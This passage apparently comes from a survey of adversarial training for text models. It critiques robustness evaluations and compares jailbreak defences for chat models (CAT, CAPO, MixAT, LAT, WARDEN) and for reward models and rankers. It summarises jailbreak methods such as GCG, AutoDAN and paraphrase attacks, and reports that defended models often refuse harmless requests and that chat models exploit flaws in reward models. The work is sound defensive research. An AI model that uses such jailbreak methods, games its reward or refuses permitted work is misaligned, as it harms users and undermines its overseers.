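P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a film review has d = 4. Replacing one word with synonym A would lower d to 3, while synonym B would lower it only to 3.8, so an attacker should prefer A.

| Temperature | Original text | With synonym A | With synonym B |
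|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50000100 | 0.50000075 | 0.50000095 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the three probabilities differ from 1 by less than a trillionth, and the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds them all to exactly 1. At a temperature of a million, some differences remain, but they are only a few times larger than the rounding error.

This hinders TextFooler as voting did in SAFER, because the program cannot determine which words matter or which replacements helped. It can still find a single replacement that flips the prediction.

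The temperature does not affect the prediction, which flips when d falls below zero. Any altered text that flips the prediction at one temperature therefore flips it at every other temperature.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how much this can distort a test. They trained DeBERTa normally on MR and then lowered the temperature, which raised its average confidence on clean text from 97.1% to 99.98%. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% because the model's predictions on clean text did not change. A very high temperature had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 21.0% under TextFooler and 32.2% under DeepWordBug. On AG News, the low temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6%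 to 84.8%.

Raina and colleagues call this an "illusion of robustness". They also compared TextFooler's rankings of the words in each review for the normal and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rounding probably caused the difference, because with only two labels, the temperature would not change the ranking in exact arithmetic.

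### Which training methods showed the illusion?

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Some training programs use gradient normalisation, which rescales the parameter gradient to the same length at every update. Batches that the model already classifies well then count as much as difficult ones, so training probably keeps pushing the logits apart. With gradient normalisation, even ordinary training gave DeBERTa an average confidence of 99.96%.

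To remove the illusion, Raina and colleagues recalibrated each model before attacking it:

1. Find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the correct labels of some clean validation texts.
2. Run the attack on the model with its logits divided by this temperature.
3. Test the altered texts on the original model.

The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler. DDi-AT is a method from image research that combines the gradients from several PGD perturbations.

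| Training | Gradient normalisation | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| PGD | No | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| FreeLB | No | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| ASCC | No | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD | Yes | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| ASCC | Yes | 54.3 | 15.1 |
| DDi-AT | Yes | 56.5 | 18.4 |

PGD and FreeLB in their usual form did not show the illusion. Their gains over ordinary training were small, about 2 points under TextFooler and 4 to 6 under DeepWordBug and PWWS, but remained after recalibration. With gradient normalisation, PGD seemed to triple the model's robustness, but recalibration removed the whole gain. FreeLB also showed the illusion with gradient normalisation, though Raina and colleagues give no figures for it. They did not test InfoBERT or TAVAT.

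Transferred attacks did not reveal the problem. DDi-AT had 52.5% accuracy on TextFooler texts made against the ordinary model, but only 18.4% under a direct attack after recalibration.

Recalibration can also fail. Fitting the probabilities to clean texts did not help the model with the very high temperature, so Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which DeepWordBug did the most damage on validation texts. That temperature brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%. Platt scaling, another common way to recalibrate a classifier, raised the same model's accuracy under TextFooler to 70.3%, which made the illusion much worse.

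### Does training at a high temperature help?

Raina and colleagues also propose dividing the logits by a high temperature during training only, as a defence. At T = 10, a logit difference of 40 gives the same probability as a difference of 4 at T = 1, so training pushes the logits much further apart. When the temperature returns to 1 for testing, the model is extremely confident, and the illusion arises under these conditions.

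DeBERTa trained at T = 200 kept 56.6% accuracy on MR under TextFooler without recalibration, but 26.8% with it. The comparable model trained at T = 1 kept 18.8% after recalibration, so only 8 of the apparent 38 points of improvement were real. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

The defence also helped when combined with embedding perturbations. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.7% to 24.6% for PGD and from 19.5% to 25.2% for FreeLB. However, the FreeLB baseline has the same figures as the earlier model without gradient normalisation, so the FreeLB comparison may include the effect of gradient normalisation as well as recalibration.

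The benefit depends on the dataset. On AG News, training at T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% when Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 training texts. They suggest that larger logit differences make predictions harder to flip. This cannot be the full explanation, because multiplying all the logits by ten also enlarges the differences without changing any prediction. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

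### The highest scores in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin report much larger gains from temperature training in their benchmark. On SST-2 under TextFooler, BERT kept 41.63% accuracy after training at T = 10 and 43.27% with their own variant, compared with 8.57% for FreeLB and 6.59% for ordinary training. They attribute these results to temperature training, which they say counteracts the illusion of robustness. But Raina and colleagues found that temperature training creates this illusion unless the tester recalibrates the model, and Wang and Lin describe only attacks with default settings and mention no recalibration.

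Both papers report attacks using TextFooler's default settings on models trained at T = 10 on MR and MRPC. The table shows accuracy under attack after ordinary training, then after training at T = 10.

| Dataset | Model | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BERT | 21.0 → 25.9 | 3.9 → 35.3 |
| MR | RoBERTa | 17.0 → 22.0 | 6.8 → 42.4 |
| MR | DeBERTa | 18.8 → 23.2 | 9.9 → 47.8 |
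| MRPC | DeBERTa | 38.8 → 43.9 | 3.0 → 50.8 |

The gains are 4 to 5 points with recalibration, compared with 31 to 48 points in the benchmark. The table therefore suggests that most of the benchmark's gains are illusory. It cannot show the exact share because the undefended models also differ considerably between the two papers, and neither paper explains why.

In the recalibrated tests on MR, training at T = 10 multiplied BERT's odds of a correct answer by 1.3. By a rough calculation, the same improvement in odds on SST-2 would raise BERT's score from 6.59% to about 8.5%, almost exactly FreeLB's score. The benchmark therefore does not establish that temperature training is a better defence than FreeLB, let alone five times better.

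TextFooler used an average of 148 queries per sentence against BERT trained at T = 10 and 90 against ordinary BERT. This difference doesn't settle the question either, because a program that can't identify which words matter also wastes queries.

Wang and Lin's variant, which scored 43.27%, sets the temperature to 10 + 0.5H, where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels and natural logarithms, H is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain the 1.6-point gain over a fixed temperature. The gain amounts to about 30 sentences and could be chance.

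A simple test for the illusion would be to divide the trained model's logits by 10, which restores the probabilities it learned to produce, and then attack the model again with TextFooler. Label smoothing also beat the embedding methods on single sentences. Its lead is less suspect because it lowers confidence only moderately, but it needs the same check.

### How many attack texts keep their meaning?

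*Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of automatically generated attack texts either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

This figure comes from building AdvGLUE, a set of 4,978 adversarial test examples for five GLUE tasks. The developers used 14 methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, paraphrasing programs and collections of examples written by people. They ran the automatic word and sentence attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, then filtered the results:

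1. They kept only texts that fooled all three models.
2. They discarded texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts most similar to the originals.
3. Five trained annotators labelled each remaining text. It stayed in the set only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label.

The 90% figure includes all the texts lost in these steps, not only those that people rejected. The automatic steps removed about 60% to 80% of the texts because they did not fool all three models or had too many changed words. Of the texts that reached the annotators, about 50% to 70% failed, about 30% to 40% because the annotators disagreed and about 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label.

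This is still a serious problem, although the rate may not apply to attack texts in general. Texts that fool three models may be more likely to have changed in meaning, but the limit on changed words removes some of the worst edits. Jin and colleagues found much higher validity when they checked TextFooler's texts themselves, but they did not require four out of five people to agree on each text.

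Validity also varies between attacks. On SST-2, agreement between annotators before filtering was 0.20 for TextFooler's texts and 0.50 for TextBugger's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. People can often still understand the misspelled words that TextBugger produces, but a poor synonym from TextFooler may leave them unsure what the writer meant.

Even the filtered set contains doubtful examples. One question in *Adversarial GLUE* originally asked which people you have never met "have influenced your life the most". The attack replaced "influenced" with "infected", but the question's label still marks it as equivalent to one about influence. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 85% to 92% of the texts, depending on the task.

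Invalid texts lower every model's measured accuracy, but not necessarily by the same amount. They favour models whose predictions stay the same when a text's meaning changes, and embedding perturbations may train models to behave this way.

### How the defences scored on AdvGLUE

The table gives scores in percent for RoBERTa-large. The MNLI score averages the matched and mismatched parts, and the QQP score averages accuracy and F1. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the scores on the four tasks other than RTE.

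| Training | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | All five | Without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| FreeLB | 61.7 | 29.6 | 62.3 | 36.6 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| SMART | 50.9 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 70.4 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InfoBERT | 47.6 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 47.7 |

SMART leads plain RoBERTa by 3.5 points overall, FreeLB is about level with it, and InfoBERT is 4.2 points behind. The official AdvGLUE leaderboard confirms these totals. (The paper's text gives SMART's gain as 3.71 points, but its own scores give 3.50.)

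SMART leads only because of its score on RTE, which has just 304 test examples. Plain RoBERTa scores below chance on them. Without RTE, all three defences do worse than ordinary training. RTE scores can vary greatly between training runs, and the table gives only one result per method, so even SMART's lead is uncertain.

AdvGLUE also breaks the scores down by type of attack, averaged over tasks.

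| Type of text | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.5 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 55.5 |
| TextBugger | 57.2 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 60.5 | 52.9 | 65.1 | 59.0 |
| Added distractions, such as random web links | 41.9 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 31.5 |
| Templates testing negation and the order of events | 37.8 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 34.3 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | 29.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

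FreeLB does worse than ordinary training on all three kinds of word-level attack, the changes it is supposed to resist. It does much better on the templates and on ANLI, which test understanding more than resistance to altered words. The averages weight small and large tasks equally, so the small RTE task also affects SMART's lead on word-level attacks.

AdvGLUE should, if anything, favour the defended models, because its attacks targeted ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models. InfoBERT's poor result may partly reflect its settings, since its GLUE score was also 2.4 points below plain RoBERTa's. AdvGLUE's developers had to search for settings because no GLUE results for InfoBERT existed. But they knew the method well, as Boxin Wang was the first author of both the InfoBERT and AdvGLUE papers.

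AdvGLUE solves much of the validity problem but does not replace direct attacks. Its developers published the previously hidden test set in January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it.

### What a sound evaluation needs

Raina and colleagues recalibrated direct attacks on PGD and FreeLB but did not have people check the altered texts. AdvGLUE's developers had people check the texts but did not attack the defended models directly. A sound comparison of PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT needs both, along with several controls:

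1. **Direct attacks under equal limits.** Attack every model separately with at least two kinds of word change, and state the limits on changed words, similarity and queries.
2. **Recalibration.** Report each model's average confidence and its accuracy under attack before and after recalibration. If confidence is close to an even split between the labels, choose the temperature by running attacks on validation texts.
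3. **A control for overconfidence.** Multiply an undefended model's logits by a large number and attack it again. If its measured robustness rises, the attack is vulnerable to the illusion.
4. **Human checks for each defence.** Ask several people to label a random sample of the successful attack texts without seeing the original labels. A robust model may force the program to make larger edits, so the share of invalid texts can differ between defences.
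5. **Changes that should alter the answer.** Include contrast sets as well as attacks.
6. **Equal tuning and repeated training.** Give each method a similar search over settings and report the spread over several random seeds. In the recalibrated TextFooler tests on MR, the model trained at T = 200 had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, more than many of the differences between defences.
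7. **Clean accuracy on the same models.** Measure it on the exact models under attack, so that a method cannot combine its best clean score from one setting with its best robustness from another.

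## Do the methods work on large generative models, rankers and reward models?

Training with embedding perturbations makes chat models much harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but it often makes them refuse harmless requests too. In rankers and reward models, small perturbations usually preserve or slightly improve task quality. They protect these models somewhat against altered words but little against inserted text.

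### From wrong labels to harmful answers

A generative language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around this training. Some attack programs search for extra tokens to add to a request, while others use a second language model to reword it.

Training on jailbreaks is slow because each one takes so long to find. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,570 passes through the model for one prompt from GCG, an attack that adds tokens, even in a shortened version. A ten-step search for an embedding perturbation takes 20, counting forward and backward passes separately. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), therefore perturbs the embeddings of harmful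 requests. Each training example has a request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. The perturbation makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(ŷ | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Training then solves

min over θ of E [ log p(ŷ | x + δ*) − log p(y | x + δ*) ] − E [ log p(y′ | x′) ]

The first term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary conversations, with prompts x′ and good answers y′. Without it, a model could do well on the first two terms by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues use seven ordinary examples for each harmful one and give each of the first two terms half the weight of the third.

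| Part | PGD for a classifier | CAT for a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the perturbation | Raise the loss on the correct label | Raise the probability of one harmful answer |
| Radius | One limit for the whole text | The same limit for each token |
| Ascent step | Along the gradient, with length α | α times the sign of each gradient entry |
| Training target | The correct label | The refusal, and away from the harmful answer |
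| Unaltered text | Optional | Ordinary conversations, without perturbation |

Because the radius applies to each token, a 20-token request can move by a total of up to ε√20, or about 4.5ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average embedding size, such as 0.05 for Mistral-7B. The sign steps, unlike PGD's steps, move every token equally far, even those that barely affect the answer.

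CAT is also not a strict min-max problem, because it chooses the perturbation only to raise the probability of ŷ, without accounting for the refusal. A different perturbation within the radius might increase the full training loss more.

A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model p with the original model p₀ and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log [ p(y | x + δ*) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ*) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

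(The published objective has a minus sign in front of the square, which would push h away from its target.) With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should then be about 7.4 times what it was in the original model, even under the perturbation. With a fixed target, training pushes the model less toward refusing everything.

### Does the protection carry over to real prompts?

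Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG adds tokens, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts, and PAIR uses another language model to reword the request. R2D2, an earlier defence, trains directly on GCG prompts. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations out of 10. The last column is the percentage of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

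| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.39 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.53 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.76 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.64 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
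| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.74 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.81 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.28 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.51 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.74 | 42.5 |

(The published table labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO, but the paper's text treats it as CAT.)

CAT sharply reduces GCG's success on every model in the table, although training never uses a GCG prompt. It is less reliable against PAIR, which rewords the request. PAIR still succeeds on 77.5% of requests with Mistral, and as often as before with Phi-3. All the defended models also score lower on MT-Bench.

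The gain depends on the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's objective but no perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. It fell by 62.5 points with a single ascent step and 52.5 with ten, though the single-step model scored slightly lower on exam questions. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models.

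Standard exams can miss excessive refusals because testers usually leave out the chat format that surrounds a user's message. With this format, the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions, the R2D2 model refused 308, and the original model refused none. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse commands.

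By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, CAPO needs 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. The difference in cost is much smaller. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MixAT* that training Zephyr costs $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2, about ten times as much.

### Hidden layers and paraphrases

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the network's hidden vectors instead of the input embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2024) splits the model into two parts. The first turns the prompt into hidden vectors, and the second turns these into an answer. PGD searches for a perturbation of the hidden vectors within an L2 radius, and training makes the second part more likely to produce the harmless answer despite the perturbation. Like CAT, this method needs pairs of harmful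 and harmless answers.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a method that adds random noise of a fixed size to selected hidden layers and trains the model to give its original response. The method uses no gradient search, much like R3F, which dropped the search from SMART. After 20 training steps, it blends the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability.

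MixAT instead stays at the input and changes where the search starts. A language model first rewrites the harmful request in a persuasive form, and the embedding search then starts from this paraphrase:

S = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Half the batches use paraphrases and half use the plain request. GAT used a similar idea for classifiers, starting some of its searches from texts with real word substitutions.

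Dékány and colleagues tested the methods by making each harmful request plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak. They counted a request as successful if at least one of the seven attempts worked. They also measured how many harmless requests each model answered, using 250 from XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive refusal. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless ones answered. They trained the defended models themselves.

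| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 98.8 | 90 / 98.0 | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 98.8 |
| CAT | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 82.5 / 42.0 |
| LAT | 97.5 / 93.2 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 75 / 78.8 | – |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 / 94.0 | 70 / 84.4 | 85 / 71.6 | 100 / 92.0 |
| MixAT | 15 / 74.0 | 25 / 40.0 | 15 / 40.4 | 7.5 / 47.2 |

MixAT is by far the most robust, and its lead is too large to be due to chance even with only 40 harmful requests. Training on both paraphrases and embedding perturbations matters, since neither CAT nor paraphrases alone come close. When Dékány and colleagues alternated between the two instead of stacking them, attacks succeeded on 22.5% of requests with Zephyr and 37.5% with Llama3. That is only three and five more requests than with MixAT, so the benefit of stacking is less certain.

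After training with MixAT, three of the four models refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. CAT leads to about as many refusals but protects much less. This loss of helpfulness is barely visible in exam scores. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT lowers the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 81.1% to 80.7%.

LAT's results depend heavily on tuning. A Llama3 model released by LAT's developers complied with 40% of harmful requests and answered 63.6% of the harmless ones, but Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce it with the public code. A second version of LAT on Zephyr cut the attack success rate to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

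Adversarial examples also become outdated during training, as they did with A2T. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's examples once, against the original model, the attack success rate on Llama3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. Training with MixAT costs less than with CAT, at about $11 for Zephyr, mainly because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding a small share of GCG prompts halved the attack success rate on Zephyr to 7.5% but raised the cost to $80.

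MixAT stores its changes in small extra matrices, so users can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by scaling them. On Zephyr, scaling them to between half and full strength gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Testing each prompt only once can miss failures. With more random sampling, the model's average rate of harmful answers hardly changed, but the model was more likely to give at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

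### Why should embedding perturbations help against real prompts?

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result for a much simpler model. Each prompt contains N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where the hidden vector w differs from prompt to prompt. The model must use these examples to predict w·x for a new x. It multiplies every x by an embedding matrix W, then applies one attention layer without the usual softmax.

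During training, an adversary shifts each embedded example Wxᵢ by up to ε. During testing, an attacker shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, before the embedding. This stands for a jailbreak that adds tokens to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang bound the expected squared error under this attack:

risk ≤ C₁ (1 + Mρ²/N²) Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σmin⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σmin is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator, which lowers the bound on the risk from attacks on the input.

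The link between the two spaces is real, but the bound explains less than it seems to. For a fixed W, the formula for the trained model shows that its predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, whatever the examples are. A model that always answers zero is perfectly stable but useless, like a chat model that refuses everything. The bound counts its error in C₂, which does not shrink. The singular values also depend on training and may change with ε. If training enlarges the embeddings, the benefit of a larger radius can disappear, as in the loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed.

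Another problem is that the effect is small. If W has singular values 1 and 2, the fraction in the bound is 17/(1 + ε⁴). Raising ε from 0 to 0.05, the value in Fu and Wang's experiments, lowers this fraction by less than 0.001%. The radius ε matters in this bound only when it is comparable to the smallest singular value.

The proof also replaces the training loss with an upper bound and assumes a particular starting point for the parameters. Inputs are continuous Gaussian vectors, so the attacker shifts them slightly instead of choosing tokens. The model has no equivalent of a harmful answer, a refusal or a second loss on ordinary prompts.

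Fu and Wang use the bound to design a regulariser, β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)², which pulls the singular values towards their mean, σ̄. In the example, changing the singular values from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 1.5 lowers the fraction from 17 to about 2. They call CAT with this regulariser ER-CAT.

They tested six models with six attacks on 100 harmful requests, trying each attack prompt five times. The table shows the average of the six success rates, which the paper does not report. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which a language model rated the tested model's answer above one from an older OpenAI model, adjusted for answer length.

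| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

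Compared with CAT, ER-CAT makes Vicuna and Mistral more useful but somewhat less robust. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 become more robust and lose a little usefulness. Gemma hardly changes, and Llama-3.1 loses 16 points of win rate with no gain in average robustness.

These differences may not come from the regulariser, because Fu and Wang also gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the two effects. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 produced no steady trend, so it adds no evidence that the regulariser is responsible.

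### Is the information-theoretic method of 2026 related to InfoBERT?

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce WARDEN, which gives more weight to the harmful requests that a model handles worst. It leaves the perturbations unchanged and replaces the average adversarial loss of a batch with

λr + (λ + κ) log [ (1/B) Σ exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) ]

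Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, B is the number of examples, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. r limits how far the example weights may move from equal weighting, measured by KL divergence. The method either learns λ or solves for the best value in each batch. Each example's weight in training is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight if λ + κ is 1, and 55% if it is 10.

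WARDEN has little in common with InfoBERT. Its KL divergence compares two ways of weighting the training examples. Unlike InfoBERT's two regularisers, WARDEN has no mutual-information term and does not constrain the embeddings or the sentence vector. Both methods can be added to an existing perturbation method, but so can many other regularisers.

WARDEN reduces attack success most where the original defence was weak. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% when combined with CAPO, and from 10% to about 5.7% when combined with CAT. Usefulness changed little in either case. On Zephyr, it cut CAPO's rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama3 with MixAT, attack success fell from 3.1% to 1.25%, and the share of harmless requests answered rose from 90% to 100%.

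Zhang and colleagues again used 40 harmful requests, so the changes from MixAT's low rates amount to very few answers. Their four tests were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. None of these uses a second language model to reword the request, the type of attack against which CAT was weakest in the MixAT study. Stronger reweighting stopped helping beyond r = 0.1, perhaps because a few difficult examples then dominated training.

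### Models that score texts

Search engines use retrievers to find passages in a large collection and rerankers to sort the best candidates. Reward models score answers to help train chat models to write ones people prefer. All three assign a number to a text, so failure is easier to define than for a chat model. An attack works if a bad text outscores a good one.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compared several kinds of adversarial training on these models. Their PGD starts from a random perturbation, takes one step, and adds the resulting loss to the ordinary one. For real text changes, they penalise the model when an altered text scores higher than the original:

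penalty = w · max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

where s is the score and w a weight. One version swaps tokens chosen with the gradient, another makes simple spelling and word-order changes, and a third inserts unrelated sentences. For retrievers and rerankers, the third version also inserts the search query into irrelevant passages.

The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 edits, and how often an inserted sentence raised a good text's score. Quality is a ranking score for the first two models and, for the reward model, accuracy at predicting preferences.

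| Model | Training | Edits needed, spelling and word order | Edits needed, token swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 63 | 16 | 31.2 | 57.0 |
| Retriever | PGD | 80 | 17 | 28.2 | 58.1 |
| Retriever | Token swaps | 66 | 18 | 30.2 | 56.8 |
| Retriever | Inserted text | 64 | 16 | 10.2 | 57.0 |
| Retriever | Combined | 163 | 24 | 10.4 | 57.7 |
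| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | PGD | 168 | 76 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Reranker | Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2 | 61.9 |
| Reranker | Combined | 273 | 151 | 0.3 | 62.4 |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 2.3 | 63.3 |
| Reward model | PGD | 148 | 123 | 2.0 | 63.3 |
| Reward model | Token swaps | 226 | 258 | 2.0 | 63.2 |
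| Reward model | Inserted text | 163 | 142 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Reward model | Combined | 276 | 272 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

PGD makes every model somewhat harder to fool with altered words. Training on token swaps helps rerankers and reward models more than PGD does, but neither method helps much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text helps against those, and it also protects reward models against altered words better than PGD does. The combined method, which uses PGD and all three kinds of text change, gives the broadest protection.

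PGD's main benefit is better task quality in retrievers and rerankers, but the gains are not uniform. With the largest radius tested, the retriever still scored higher on average than with ordinary training, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 51.6 to 42.5.

The combined reward models also improved the chat models trained with them. A chat model in training acts like an attacker because it learns to exploit any flaw in the reward model that earns a high score. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B once with an ordinary reward model and once with a combined one. A language model judge rated the combined version's answers better 46.3% of the time and the ordinary version's better 42.6% of the time, with ties in the rest. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically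 significant, but the experiment does not show how much PGD contributed.

Larger models are not always safer. Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models from one family, none of which had adversarial training as far as they knew. The 3-billion-parameter version took the most edits to fool, while inserted sentences succeeded most often against the 8-billion-parameter version.

Small attack budgets can make these defences look much stronger than they are. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever that they had trained heavily on spelling and word-order changes. With up to 128 edits and a narrow search, the attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the undefended model. With up to 512 edits and a wider search, it succeeded 78.0% of the time against the defended model and 99.7% against the undefended one. The defence raised the average number of edits needed from 63 to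 263, which slowed the attacker considerably, but the larger attack still usually succeeded.
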